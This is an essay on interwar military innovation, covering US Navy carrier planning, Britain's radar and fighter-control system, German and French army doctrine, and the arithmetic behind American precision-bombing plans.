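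The Navy's building programmes are stronger evidence than anyone's opinions. In 1934 the Navy moved the War College out of the Chief of Naval Operations' office and into its school system, and the college stopped citing war games in its advice. Two years later a new treaty removed the limit on total carrier tonnage. The gamers' arguments from 1931 all supported a large carrier programme, but the Navy ordered one carrier in its 1938 programme and none in the next two. When the Secretary of the Navy asked in 1938 which new designs should come first, the General Board ranked a 45,000-ton battleship first of five and a carrier last. A ten-year plan from about the same time had 16 battleships and six carriers. In 1940 the Board thought it wise to request a carrier or two because of the "present popularity of aviation in Congress", and in its memo it discussed improvements that might be made "before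 carriers are scrapped".

Planners did not derive the large wartime carrier force from a reasoned estimate of what an Orange war would need. They had first proposed enlarging the fleet by 25%, with four new carriers. After France fell in 1940, Congress approved a 70% increase, with 11 carriers. Friedman suspects that somebody scaled up the earlier figure (4 × 70/25 is 11.2). The programme also included more battleships, and the Navy did not clearly put carriers first until 1942, when steel ran short.

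The admirals had reasons to put battleships ahead of carriers. Congress had tied new construction to the proportions in the old treaties, which favoured battleships, and in 1939 nobody had shown that carrier aircraft could sink a modern battleship in the open sea. Even in 1944 and 1945, sinking Japan's two biggest battleships took large numbers of aircraft from several carriers. The Pacific became a carrier war partly because Japan put the American battle line out of action at Pearl Harbor and then held back its own until 1944. Orange planning and the war games strongly influenced the design of American carriers and how officers used them, but had much less effect on how many the Navy built.

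### A present problem or a vision of future war?

A sceptic can accept all of this history and still deny that it supports planning from a vision of the future. On this reading, the Navy and Marines succeeded because they were working on a specific problem, defined by the width of the ocean, the islands Japan held, and the bases the treaty forbade.

Van Tol concludes that many carrier innovations began as attempts to solve particular problems, and far fewer began with someone asking what a new technology might be good for. Daniels (2023), in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, recommends that the Pentagon start from particular problems today, arguing that a definite opponent and theatre made the Navy's experiments sharper. The part of Orange planning most like a vision of future war was the great battleship engagement, and it proved the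 least accurate part. Most of the fighting resembled the long approach that planners had expected to come before that engagement.

However, the opponent was less definite than Daniels suggests. Van Tol describes the 1920s as a time without a clear enemy, and thinks rivalry with Britain drove much of the early carrier work. American officers knew so little about Japanese naval aviation that Orange aircraft in the war games usually had the characteristics of American ones. The Japanese had just as definite an opponent, but still did not train enough pilots. A specific problem helped, but officers also had to play it through to the end in the games and be willing to lose.

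The sceptic's claim that the problem was a present one is weaker. When Ellis wrote in 1921, war with Japan was 20 years away. There was no Fleet Marine Force or landing craft, and no American carrier in service. Orange planning was therefore an operating concept rather than doctrine, and it stayed open to revision for most of its life. Planners worked on the same problem for two decades while they replaced the route, the carrier designs and the war-game rules.

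Even the blockade, the most stable element of the plan, did not happen as planners had imagined. War gamers explored unrestricted submarine attacks on Japan's trade only on a small scale, because such attacks would sink neutral British merchant ships, which they considered politically unacceptable. By December 1941 Britain was also fighting Japan, so the objection no longer applied, and American submarines began the campaign that the games had largely left out.

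## Britain's air defence system, 1934–1940

Britain's air defence planners had a rough deadline, unlike the officers who worked on War Plan Orange. In February 1934 a committee of service chiefs and senior officials named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy", and the Army's General Staff thought Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939. Many of the people in charge doubted that any defence against bombers could work. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, said in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". The RAF's leaders thought attack was the best defence, much as American airmen were coming to believe, and wanted most of the force to be bombers.

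### Waiting on the ground

To stop a bomber, fighters have to reach its height and path before it reaches the target. They can patrol all day or wait on the ground until somebody reports a raid. Collier (1957) explains in the official history, *The Defence of the United Kingdom*, that constant patrols would quickly have worn out the squadrons. Waiting takes far fewer aircraft, but it works only if the warning comes early enough.

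Britain had built its defences around early warning since 1917. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* traces the method to Major General E. B. Ashmore, who defended London against German bombers with guns, fighters and observers under a single command. In the 1920s, planners put the main fighter zone 35 miles inland so that fighters had time to take off and climb to 14,000 feet before the bombers arrived. But bombers had roughly doubled their speed since 1918. A bomber takes 21 minutes to cover 35 miles at 100 miles an hour, but only ten and a half at 200. The fighter zone could not move much further back because London was behind it. By 1933, Air Marshal Robert Brooke-Popham, who commanded the home air defences, thought observers could no longer give enough notice of fast day bombers, and he proposed patrols as one remedy.

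Alexander calls Baldwin's remark disingenuous, because in the 1931 exercises fighters waiting on the ground intercepted 83% of day raids and 46% of night raids on London. Collier thinks Baldwin had reason to say it. The exercises tested the defences only against the bombers of 1931, and an intercepted bomber would not always be shot down. Baldwin probably underrated the defences of the day, but he was close to right about how they would fare against later bombers.

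The planners therefore knew they lacked a way to detect aircraft well out to sea. Researchers had tried collecting the sound of engines with concrete "acoustic mirrors" up to 200 feet long. They had also considered detecting the engines' heat or the electrical effects of their ignition, but none of the three methods was good enough.

### From a death ray to a chain of masts

In late 1934 the Air Ministry set up the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence, usually called the Tizard Committee after its chairman, Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College London. H. E. Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, had suggested the committee, partly to find out whether radiation could damage an approaching aircraft, like the popular idea of a "death ray". Wimperis put the question to Robert Watson-Watt, a radio researcher at the National Physical Laboratory.

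Watson-Watt answered that a death ray would not work but that radio might locate an aircraft. He had been measuring the height of the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, by timing radio echoes from it. An echo from an aircraft 40 miles away would return in less than half a millisecond. *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999) shows that Watson-Watt needed only simple calculations to reach his conclusions.

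Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, in charge of RAF research, wanted evidence that an aircraft would return a usable echo. According to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*, a proposed grant of £10,000 depended on a successful test. On 26 February 1935, Watson-Watt's team set up a receiver about six miles from the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry. They arranged two antennas so that the transmitter's direct signal cancelled out but reflections did not, according to Physics Today's *First field test of radar* (2015). A Heyford bomber then flew back and forth at 6,000 feet. One run was disappointing, but the other three gave clear echoes at ranges up to eight miles. That range was far too short for air defence, but the test gave Dowding the evidence he wanted, and he recommended spending more than the £10,000 first proposed.

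The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) reports that by the end of July a small team on the Suffolk coast could detect aircraft 39 miles away. By the end of the year the ministry had stopped work on acoustic mirrors and won approval for five radar stations around the Thames Estuary. Building them took longer than expected, and in the summer of 1937 only one worked satisfactorily. Waiting for all five before starting on the other 15 in the chain would have delayed its completion until at least the spring of 1940, so the ministry decided to go ahead with the whole chain at once.

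Few people could do this work, so choosing one device meant delaying another. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford professor who advised Winston Churchill, pressed for alternatives such as aerial mines, which were explosives hung in the bombers' path. Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, writes that Lindemann undermined the Tizard Committee's work on radar. Sholto Douglas, an RAF officer who worked closely with Tizard, thought Lindemann never really believed in radar. Campbell is Douglas's daughter and argues that historians have given her father too little credit, so her article presents one side of the dispute. Lindemann had also called for a government scientific committee on air defence in August 1934, before Tizard's existed. Radar was chosen over the alternatives, and the few experts who understood it gave the long-range coastal stations priority over radar for night fighters,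 guns and ships.

### Practising without radar

Controllers who knew a bomber's position still had to direct a fighter to it. In July 1936 Tizard asked the Air Staff how long an interception would take if controllers received a bomber's approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. Douglas organised trials, which began that August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. No radar station could yet supply reports, so the RAF gave the controllers positions of the kind that radar would later provide.

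At first the bombers flew a straight, agreed course at a known height, and fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers began to turn at will, controllers had to keep working out new courses, which caused delays and some complete misses. By April 1937, controllers brought fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing its height, speed and course in 17 of 20 trials.

The basic geometry of an interception is an isosceles triangle whose base is the line between the fighter and the bomber. If both aircraft fly at the same speed and their courses make equal angles with the base, they reach the triangle's apex together. The team considered automatic calculating equipment, but Wing Commander E. O. Grenfell, who commanded the station, found that a practised controller could judge the course by eye.

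The interception trials were fairly easy tests. The Westland Wallace aircraft that stood in for bombers were so slow that they delayed work on intercepting several formations at once. Still, the trials sometimes failed, and the RAF had a working method of interception before the chain of stations existed. According to the Air Ministry's history, the trials produced the technique that won the Battle of Britain.

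### From echo to interception

By 1940 the finished system, now usually called the Dowding system, worked as follows.

1. A radar station on the coast detects aircraft over the sea. It measures their distance to within a mile or two, but errors in direction can misplace them by up to 20 miles. Its estimates of height and numbers are often poor.
2. Operators telephone their reports to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory in Middlesex. Staff there rely on the distances and combine those from different stations. If two stations 30 miles apart on a straight coast report the same aircraft at 40 and 50 miles, it must be 40 miles straight out to sea from the nearer one.
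3. The filter room passes the corrected track to operations rooms at three levels. Fighter Command coordinates the whole defence, each group decides which squadrons in its region to send, and each sector directs them in the air.
4. When the raid crosses the coast, the radar stations can no longer follow it. Observer Corps posts track it by eye and report to the operations rooms through their own centres.
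5. The sector controller finds the fighters by taking bearings on their radio signals, then gives their pilots courses by radio until they can see the bombers.

Much of the work behind this list was organisational. A team of scientists under E. C. Williams developed the filter room's methods by comparing the actual tracks of test flights with the reported ones. They found that RAF operators with six months' regular practice read the radar better than the scientists did. The team was so useful at the 1939 summer exercises that Dowding asked for a permanent scientific section at his headquarters.

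The system owed a lot to Dowding because he had backed radar as head of research after the Daventry experiment, and then in July 1936 took over Fighter Command, which would have to use it. He and the Air Staff then planned fighter control around radar stations that did not yet work. But Dowding also inherited Ashmore's single command, a network of operations rooms and years of exercises, and the RAF had begun work on locating aircraft by their radio signals in 1928. He was not always easy to work with, and Campbell quotes letters in which he complained that the Air Ministry was arranging the Biggin Hill trials without him.

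### Fighters before bombers

In February 1937 a committee under Dowding worked out what an "ideal" air defence would need, regardless of what industry could supply. It asked for 45 fighter squadrons instead of the planned 30, and about twice as many heavy anti-aircraft guns. The Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main forum for defence policy, approved the scheme in principle that summer.

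Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, then reviewed the whole rearmament programme. Neville Chamberlain, the new prime minister, was worried that Britain could not afford to match Germany's air force. According to Alexander, Inskip's answer was to give priority to fighters and build heavy bombers later. Peden explains in *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* that Inskip put defence against air attack and protection of the trade routes first because Germany might hope to win with a sudden blow from the air, while Britain could win a long war if its economy survived. The Cabinet approved Inskip's report on 22 December 1937.

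Barry Posen, a political scientist, sees Britain's shift to fighters as civilians imposing defence on an unwilling air force. Sir Edward Ellington, the RAF's chief, was unwilling in 1934, when he refused to add fighter squadrons until the planned bomber force was complete, but Posen's account doesn't fit Dowding or Brooke-Popham. Ministers also had good technical news by late 1937. That September, according to a press report preserved by Papers Past, Inskip said air defence research had produced "very remarkable results", which he could not describe. When the civilians chose fighters, RAF officers and scientists had already shown that interception could work.

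The change was also gradual. In Collier's view, the next expansion scheme, in 1938, still put too much emphasis on bombers. It provided for only about three-quarters of the fighter squadrons in the ideal plan. After the Munich crisis that autumn, the government raised the target to 50 squadrons.

Britain built up its air defences partly at the Army's expense. Inskip's report ranked helping European allies last among defence priorities, and recommended that the Army do without the reserves it would need to fight on the Continent from the start of a war. Alexander argues that a stronger British force would have made the fall of France less likely, and that if France had not fallen, there would have been no Battle of Britain. Peden replies that in the time available, more equipment for the Army would have meant less for the RAF, and that the government could still expand the Army once the air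 defences were secure, as it began to do in 1939.

### By day in 1940

The system did its main job in the summer of 1940, when the German air force failed to defeat Fighter Command by day and Germany did not invade. On 15 August, German commanders sent bombers from Norway and Denmark against north-east England, expecting weak defences there while other formations attacked the south. According to *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations*, radar detected the northern raids at long range and the local squadrons took off in time to meet them.

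Radar gave a much less clear picture when many formations arrived together. According to the Air Ministry's history, mass raids sometimes saturated the chain that summer, giving operators and plotters more reports than they could handle. The scientists at headquarters studied the weak points and recommended splitting the single filter room among the groups, but most of that change came after the battle. The sector stations were vulnerable too. Dowding's official despatch (The London Gazette, 1946) records that a bomb at Biggin Hill killed all 40 people in a shelter trench while the operations room staff stayed at their posts.

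The air defence system's own scientists had seen it saturated, so it seems too strong to call the Battle of Britain a walk-over for the defence, as Alexander reports that the historian John Ferris does. Besides radar and good control, Britain had the advantage of factories that by 1940 were building 50% more aircraft than Germany's. Some of the RAF's preparation was poor. Its fighters still flew in restrictive formations designed for older two-gun aircraft, and the Luftwaffe was better at air fighting.

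### By night

Wood's *The Dowding System* describes the original aim as stopping daylight raids or making them too damaging to the attacker to continue. By day, bringing a fighter within three miles of a bomber was often enough, because the pilot could then find the bomber by eye. At night, getting that close was nearly useless. The coastal stations could not track bombers inland, and observers could not see them well in the dark.

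The RAF had hoped that searchlights would help fighter pilots find bombers at night. Douglas, who succeeded Dowding late in 1940, wrote in a despatch published in The Gazette that they failed because their crews relied on sound locators, which could not cope with modern aircraft, and because cloud or moonlight often hid the beams from pilots. The solution was a small radar set in the fighter. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* dates the first success with one to 19 November 1940, but the sets did not become really effective until 1941.

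In February 1936 Watson-Watt warned the Tizard Committee that effective radar by day would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud, and his team began work on airborne radar. But development was intermittent, and in April 1937 officers were still reluctant to run night interception trials. Collier defends the priorities, arguing that Britain would almost certainly have lost the daylight battle if the coastal chain had waited for more complex devices. This is a convincing reason for putting the scarce radar engineers on the coastal chain first, but a weaker one for delaying night flying trials, which could have begun without radar, as the day trials had.

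### The concept and the sensor

The night raids are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Britain had the same commanders, telephones and operations rooms by night as by day, but no adequate sensor, and the defence failed. Without radar, the concept was therefore not enough, and it would probably have failed in daylight too as bombers got faster. Even the 1935 defence plan, with many more guns and searchlights, offered only moderate safety while the early-warning problem remained unsolved.

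Radar was not enough without the concept either. A radar report could be wrong by 20 miles, and it was little use to a pilot until somebody had corrected it, passed it on and turned it into a course to fly. Churchill later wrote that the British achievement was "operational efficiency rather than novelty of equipment". The RAF could use radar quickly because it had been directing fighters from the ground since 1917 and knew what information it lacked. It also changed its plans to suit radar. In 1936, once fighters could expect to meet bombers at the coast or beyond, planners abolished the outer belt of guns and freed those guns for use elsewhere.

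But nobody derived radar from the concept. Planners had identified the need for early warning years before, and their own attempts to meet it failed. Radar came from a man who was studying the upper atmosphere and had been asked about death rays. The timing was also lucky. Five stations were ready for the exercises of August 1938, three and a half years after the Daventry test. If the test had come two years later and work had gone at the same pace, Britain would have had about five working stations in August 1940, though greater urgency might have recovered some of the lost time.

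## The German and French armies between the wars

After 1918 the German and French armies studied the same war, and by May 1940 each side had about 2,400 tanks on the western front, according to Doughty's *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. Six weeks after the Germans attacked, France signed an armistice. The French lost with an official method that their whole army followed. The Germans seem to have won without a master plan for a new kind of war, but they also had a governing idea, which was much older than the French method. Critics of concept-led planning who cite this comparison are therefore only half right.

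### Fifty-seven committees

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army in the early 1920s, put general staff officers in charge of what remained and set up 57 committees to study the war they had just lost. Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, quotes the instructions. Seeckt wanted short, concise studies on four questions:

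1. What situations came up in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
2. How well did prewar ideas deal with those situations?
3. What new guidelines came from using new weapons?
4. Which new problems still had no solution?

According to Murray, armies rarely study their last war, and when they do, they tend to look for support for what they already believe. He knows of only one other major effort to learn from the First World War, by the headquarters of the American force in France.

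The biggest unsolved problem was how to restore movement. Attackers on the western front could often break into a trench line, but the defenders usually brought up reserves before the attackers could break through. Germany badly needed an answer because it had fewer people and resources than its likely enemies and would probably lose another long war. In the 1920s it also had to think about defending itself against France and France's eastern allies, whose armies were much larger. Murray notes that in the long run the army wanted to be able to wage a war of aggression.

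German officers worked on the problem by experimenting, criticising the results and trying again. In 1922 they tested motorised troops in the Harz mountains. Seeckt approved of the exercise but wrote that "there is still much that is not clear" about how to use the vehicles, and ordered every staff to lecture on and study the report. Exercises pushed units until something went wrong, so that officers could learn why. Soldiers covered cars with plywood to represent tanks and used motorcycles to represent aircraft. Officers also followed British trials of mechanised forces from 1926 to 1934. A 1926 report concluded that tanks could help an army exploit a breakthrough, and recommended practising defence against them too.

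The German army put what it had learned into a manual, *Truppenführung*, in 1933–34. The manual warned that tanks lose the benefit of their speed when commanders tie them closely to the infantry. In 1935 a trial with a battalion-sized tank force persuaded the army's leaders to form three panzer (armoured) divisions. That summer, before the first division existed, Ludwig Beck, the chief of the general staff, was testing armoured corps in paper exercises.

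Many senior officers remained unconvinced. After one exercise Gerd von Rundstedt, a future field marshal, told the tank pioneer Heinz Guderian that it was "all nonsense". Only the Polish campaign of 1939 won over a substantial number of them. *Au contact. French tactics in the Maginot Line advance posts* (Passmore, 2026) recounts that the army, despite its victory, spent the following winter training to correct the poor reconnaissance and overuse of continuous defensive lines it had noticed in Poland. This training went mainly to the units that would lead the attack in the west.

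### A way of war that nobody designed

Historians now largely reject the idea that German officers invented "Blitzkrieg" between the wars and then carried it out. Citino (2011), in *The War Hitler Won*, calls this account largely fictitious. The German army hardly ever used the word outside quotation marks. The earliest printed use Citino has found is in a German military journal of October 1938, in an article about French manoeuvres.

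In Citino's view, the German army stood out because it saw tanks and aircraft as better tools for its traditional way of fighting, rather than looking for a new one. Since the 17th century, Prussian rulers had needed short wars because their state was poor and had stronger neighbours. Their answer was *Bewegungskrieg*, the war of movement, in which large formations manoeuvre to surround and destroy the enemy's army early. It depended on junior commanders who could act without waiting for orders. To fight this way, a panzer division combined tanks with infantry, artillery, engineers and supply columns that could keep up with the tanks. Officers from other branches, such as the infantryman Erwin Rommel, found these divisions fairly easy to command because the principles were familiar.

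In a passage quoted in *On Future Thinking and Innovation*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, the historians Barry Watts and Williamson Murray conclude from cases like this that peacetime innovation is "highly nonlinear". They mean that it depends on so many interacting people, habits and events that small differences at the start can decide whether it succeeds, so no central office can plan the result in advance. They still want armed forces to keep developing visions of future war, but they expect these visions to be vague and incomplete.

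Even the German plan for 1940 was settled late. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* quotes the historian Günter Roth, who calls it a myth that the German leadership planned the western campaign as a Blitzkrieg. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, at first opposed Erich von Manstein's plan to cut off the Allied armies, and it became the official plan only after Hitler intervened.

The Germans therefore had no blueprint, but they had a theory of victory, which was to destroy the enemy's army before the enemy could bring its greater resources to bear. They held firmly to this theory but left the means open, so they could adopt the tank without changing the theory.

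### Methodical battle

The French army set out its own method, known as methodical battle, in a provisional instruction of 1921. As Passmore describes it, senior commanders controlled the battle from above. In defence, troops held a continuous front and, if the enemy broke through, sealed off the breach before counterattacking. In attack, they advanced in short bounds under the cover of their guns, because of the war's supposed lesson that artillery conquers ground and infantry occupies it.

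This was a reasonable response to the fighting of 1918. France had lost more than a million and a quarter men, many of them in failed offensives. In the spring of 1918 Germany's elite assault regiments wore themselves out against French defences arranged in depth, and ordinary French units went on to win. That August General Eugène Debeney's army made tightly controlled attacks, with heavy artillery support and fairly light losses. Debeney later ran the war college, which taught these attacks as the model. But the attacks were not typical even of 1918, and France never made a study as broad as Seeckt's.

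The method also suited the soldiers France expected to have. From 1929 conscripts served for one year and then stayed in the reserve until they were 48. In 1925 the army consulted eight senior corps commanders, and five thought that reserve sergeants and corporals could not lead even a small combat group. With so little trust in its junior leaders, the army had good reason to ask them to follow orders rather than use their own judgement.

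Planners then fitted training and equipment to the method. Each combat group centred on a light machine gun that took several men to operate. This helped the group hold a line but made it slow to manoeuvre, and the regulations forbade it to improvise. Officials planning the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the German border, chose large underground forts over scattered blockhouses, partly because officers could keep their men in sight. According to Small Wars Journal, the army spent only 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. Field telephones and couriers were good enough for a slow-moving battle. Each of these choices made sense if the method was right, but together they made the method very hard to abandon because, for example, an army with few radios could not simply switch to fighting faster.

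French exercises seldom tested the method, because planners scripted them closely. After one in Lorraine in 1930, General Maurice Gamelin, who would command the army by the end of the decade, complained that he had seen "not an attack but a funeral procession". Yet Gamelin later forbade manoeuvres with medium tanks unless a member of the high command was present, and responded to proposals for armoured units by calling for more study. France had mechanised cavalry but did not form its first armoured division until December 1939.

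#### How much officers could say

Gamelin also made the high command the only authority on doctrine. Serving officers needed approval for every article, lecture and book. André Beaufre, a staff officer at the time, later wrote that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940".

Passmore's research shows that the silence was not complete. In 1935 an elderly general complained in the *Revue d'infanterie*, an army journal, that combat groups left leadership to poorly educated men. The high command allowed a debate, and most of those who replied, especially captains and lieutenants, argued that a young officer could not direct a whole platoon by whistle, voice and gesture, so the groups needed some freedom. New manuals in 1938–39 largely reflected this view. The 1936 instruction for large units had also moved towards initiative, allowing "sudden and brutal action" against an enemy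 who was not well dug in. French officers could therefore win an argument about how a dozen men should fight, but none of these changes removed the high command's preoccupation with control from above.

The clearest warning came from a senior general. In May and June 1938 General Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which German armour attacked through the Ardennes forest. Kiesling (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, reports that the French front soon collapsed and the imaginary Germans crossed the river Meuse after 60 hours. Two years later Guderian took 57. In his report to Paris, Prételat asked for one more infantry division, some artillery ammunition, medical units and a gas decontamination company. (Prételat's judgement was not always so good. He also persuaded the army to look again at whether people could detect troop movements with a pendulum.)

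Kiesling argues that armies look for information they can accept, and that French commanders failed to respond because they avoided thinking about a problem they had no means of solving, not because they were stupid. After the 1933 war game, American naval officers could turn to a slower advance through the islands, but Prételat's superiors would have had to reconsider their air force, their reserves and how fast the whole army worked.

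### The argument against closed concepts

*On Future Thinking and Innovation* uses the German case to argue that armies should stop commissioning comprehensive concepts of future war. It calls such concepts closed or "intentional" and recommends open or "explorative" ones instead. Anyone can write an explorative concept, and each addresses a single problem, such as how to break into a city without offering the enemy a concentrated target.

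The argument starts from the claim that nobody can know the details of a future war. A closed concept needs an agreed description of that war, because it prescribes how a whole force should fight in it. The committees that write these descriptions tend to produce platitudes or jargon. Their members also have interests to protect. Air force concepts, for example, rarely describe a future in which air power matters less. Planners then compare the imagined force with the present one and turn the differences into a list of purchases. Once a government has approved money for that list, the concept has become dogma. Anyone who doubts it also threatens the purchases, so leaders have a motive to ignore contrary evidence.

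According to the article, experiments do not solve this, because they can only refine a closed concept or send its writers back to start another. They do not produce a better rival or test whether the concept's purpose is right. Open concepts should do better because many people test many small ideas, and the army spreads whatever works without having to predict the next war. The article accepts that this approach is wasteful and hard to budget for, since much of the work will lead nowhere. Closed concepts can still suit simple problems for which an army already has the knowledge and the means. Otherwise they belong at the end of exploration, as doctrine that passes on what people have learned.

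The explanation of how a concept hardens is convincing, and it applies to any organisation that raises money based on a plan. The point about experiments seems overstated. Refuting a plan is very useful, as the 1933 war game showed, but it is much more useful when somebody has an alternative ready. This is a good reason to keep several open concepts going.

France also fits poorly with the article's advice about timing. The French wrote down methodical battle after four years of terrible experience, not as a vision of a distant future, and that is when the article says an authoritative statement should be written. Their mistake was to treat the exploration as finished. Writing the closed concept last is therefore not enough unless somebody also has the job of reopening it when weapons or enemies change.

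### A clear enemy and a strong chief

Murray draws a different lesson from the same period: armed forces with a definite enemy innovated more coherently. The German army prepared to fight Poland, Czechoslovakia and France, much as the US Navy prepared to fight Japan. On this view, German officers could experiment freely without their efforts diverging because they were all working on the same problem.

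They also had firm direction from the top. Showalter (2016), in *Seeckt, Hans von*, calls Seeckt the central figure of the interwar army and a major contributor to its mobile doctrines. Seeckt chose the questions for the committees and ordered the whole army to study the Harz report. Senior generals wrote *Truppenführung*, an official manual. This was far from a free market in ideas, and the Australian article has little on how much authority it took to keep so many people experimenting on one problem.

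A clear enemy cannot be the full explanation, though, because the French had no doubt that Germany was the threat. Seeckt had used his authority to make officers report what had gone wrong. Gamelin's authority was at least comparable, but he used it to vet what officers wrote. Money also mattered, because without the massive build-up that Hitler authorised in 1933, the German army would have had very few tanks with which to apply its excellent ideas.

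### What the 1940 campaign can prove

The defeat of France is weaker evidence about concepts than it looks. According to the publisher's summary of *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser, 2013), the German official history of the campaign, both armies had solid military systems and sound plans, and the outcome was not inevitable. Citino says Frieser shows a campaign full of chance and confusion, which the Germans won with mostly inferior tanks because their doctrine was better.

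In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch argues against the political scientist Elizabeth Kier that France and Britain were defeated because their armies carried out their doctrine badly, not because of the doctrine itself. Doctrine and execution are hard to separate in the French case. Sealing off a breach works only if reserves arrive before the enemy has moved on, and an army trained and equipped for a slow battle was likely to be late.

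Passmore warns against judging French tactics only by the collapse on the Meuse, and examines the eight months before it, when patrols fought between the Maginot Line and the German border. By his estimate, at least 1,385 French soldiers died in action there. French units soon formed small raiding groups, often at the suggestion of junior officers and sometimes modelled on captured German documents. In one ambush, a Lieutenant Guilbert placed three parties around an empty German post. The Germans came from an unexpected direction and ran into a group under a sergeant, who acted without waiting for orders and captured an officer. Many of the Germans on this front were poorly trained, and their commanders disagreed about tactics. French soldiers could evidently fight flexibly when their superiors let them. The army had begun to loosen its rules before the war, but the manuals that gave small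 groups more freedom dated only from 1938–39, so officers had little time to get used to them.

The campaign shows that methodical battle could fail disastrously against a faster enemy, but not how often it would have failed. If the Germans had kept to the plan that Halder preferred to Manstein's, the French might have had time to fight the battle they had prepared for.

### The same method in the Soviet Union

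In June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and at first the war of movement seemed to work better than ever. The German army surrounded huge Soviet forces at Bialystok, Minsk and Smolensk. By December it was outside Moscow and, by Citino's figures, had inflicted four million casualties, including about three million prisoners. But the Soviet state kept fighting. According to Citino, the method had depended on short distances, a temperate climate, and good roads and railways, and the Soviet Union offered none of these on the scale the Germans needed.

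Murray traces part of the failure to the 1920s. The German army had prepared for a war in Central Europe, so it lacked the supply system and the intelligence service for anything larger. The officers who examined their tactics so honestly took no interest in the strategic lessons of the First World War, and they repeated nearly all the same mistakes in the Second. Their theory of victory depended on the assumption that a country with far greater reserves would give up after losing its first armies. They could not test that assumption in an exercise, as they could test whether a division would break through a defended line.

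## American daylight precision bombing, 1931–1944

The German army's theory of victory depended on an assumption about when the Soviet Union would surrender. Between the wars, American airmen worked on a theory of how to make a country surrender without first defeating its army. They wrote it down step by step, so it is fairly easy to see which steps were wrong.

Instructors developed daylight precision bombing at the Air Corps Tactical School, which taught the US Army's air officers and moved to Maxwell Field, Alabama, in 1931. The Army's leaders expected the school to show officers how aircraft could support ground troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tactical School* (2003). The War Department disapproved of any talk of an overseas bombing offensive, so the instructors taught theirs as an abstract theory, according to Greer's *The Development of Air Doctrine in the Army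 Air Arm, 1917-1941* (1955). Seeckt's committees had started by studying the First World War, but the school's instructors claimed to find little of value in it, according to From Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle*, which also quotes the school's motto, "we progress unhindered by tradition".

### The industrial web

Earlier believers in air power, such as the American Billy Mitchell and the Italian Giulio Douhet, wanted to bomb whole cities. A small group at the school, including Kenneth Walker, Harold George, Robert Webster and Donald Wilson, thought that bombing a few well-chosen factories would be enough. Wilson had noticed that the lack of one lubricating ingredient could stop an entire railway, and suspected that a national economy had similar weak points. Historians call this the industrial web theory, because it treats industries as dependent on each other. The theory had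 four premises.

1. A modern economy depends on a small number of critical points. The school's 1935 textbook told officers to look for them in systems such as transport, steel, utilities and food supply.
2. Bombers can find these points and hit them from high altitude, provided they attack in daylight.
3. Bombers flying in close formation can fight off enemy fighters without an escort.
4. Once the critical points are gone, the enemy can no longer produce what it needs for war, and civilian life may become so difficult that the country sues for peace.

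The theory suited a public that disliked the bombing of civilians. By 1935 the Air Corps also had a promising bombsight and had successfully tested the B-17, a fast four-engined bomber.

### From theory to 6,860 bombers

In the summer of 1941 President Roosevelt asked what it would take to defeat the country's potential enemies. Several former instructors from the school, by then in the Air War Plans Division in Washington, wrote the air force's answer, AWPD-1, which forms *Victory Plan (Part B)*. They believed the war had already put the German economy under heavy strain. They thought that if bombers destroyed 154 selected targets, Germany would probably collapse and a land invasion might not be necessary. They set aside no bombers for attacking civilians, but they thought an all-out raid on the people of Berlin might be effective once German morale began to crack.

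| Target system | Targets | Bomber groups | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 50 | 32 | 2,240 |
| Railways | 30 | 19 | 1,330 |
| Aircraft, aluminium and magnesium plants | 30 | 19 | 1,330 |
| Synthetic oil | 27 | 17 | 1,190 |
| Inland waterways | 17 | 11 | 770 |
| Total | 154 | 98 | 6,860 |

The planners derived these numbers from bombing practice.

1. From 20,000 feet, half of all practice bombs fell within 220 feet of the aiming point along the bomber's path, and half fell within 275 feet to either side of it. One bomb therefore had a chance of 0.123 × 0.097, or about 1.2%, of hitting a target 100 feet square.
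2. To be 90% sure of at least one hit, the planners allowed 220 bombers per target, counting only one bomb for each. A group sent 36 aircraft on a mission, so it would need about six missions.
3. Crews would aim less well in combat. British figures from 15 attacks on a single target suggested that errors would be 2.25 times as large. Bombs scatter in two directions, so the force had to grow by 2.25<sup>2</sup>, or about five times, to 30 group missions per target.
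4. The weather over Germany favoured steady bombing for only six months a year. At eight missions a month, a group could fly 48. The 154 targets required 4,620 missions, which is just over 96 groups, or 98 after rounding up for each target system. With 70 aircraft in a group, the total was 6,860.

Britain and the Suez area had airfields for only 3,842 of these aircraft. Until American factories could supply bombers with a 4,000-mile radius, the planners proposed to give each aircraft two crews and fly it twice as often.

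This is a very explicit form of concept-led planning, because anybody who doubted a number could see where it came from. But the arithmetic covered only the second premise. The planners had no comparable figures on whether the bombers would survive or whether Germany would collapse, and they admitted they needed more information on the target systems. Their successors sounded more confident. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, part of the 1942 plan, asked for 2,965 bombers and left "no doubt" that destroying its targets would be decisive.

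### What the peacetime tests left out

After the war, Americans could check the theory against German records. The Secretary of War had set up the US Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944. Its staff inspected several hundred German plants and cities and questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987) reprints the Survey's summary report of September 1945.

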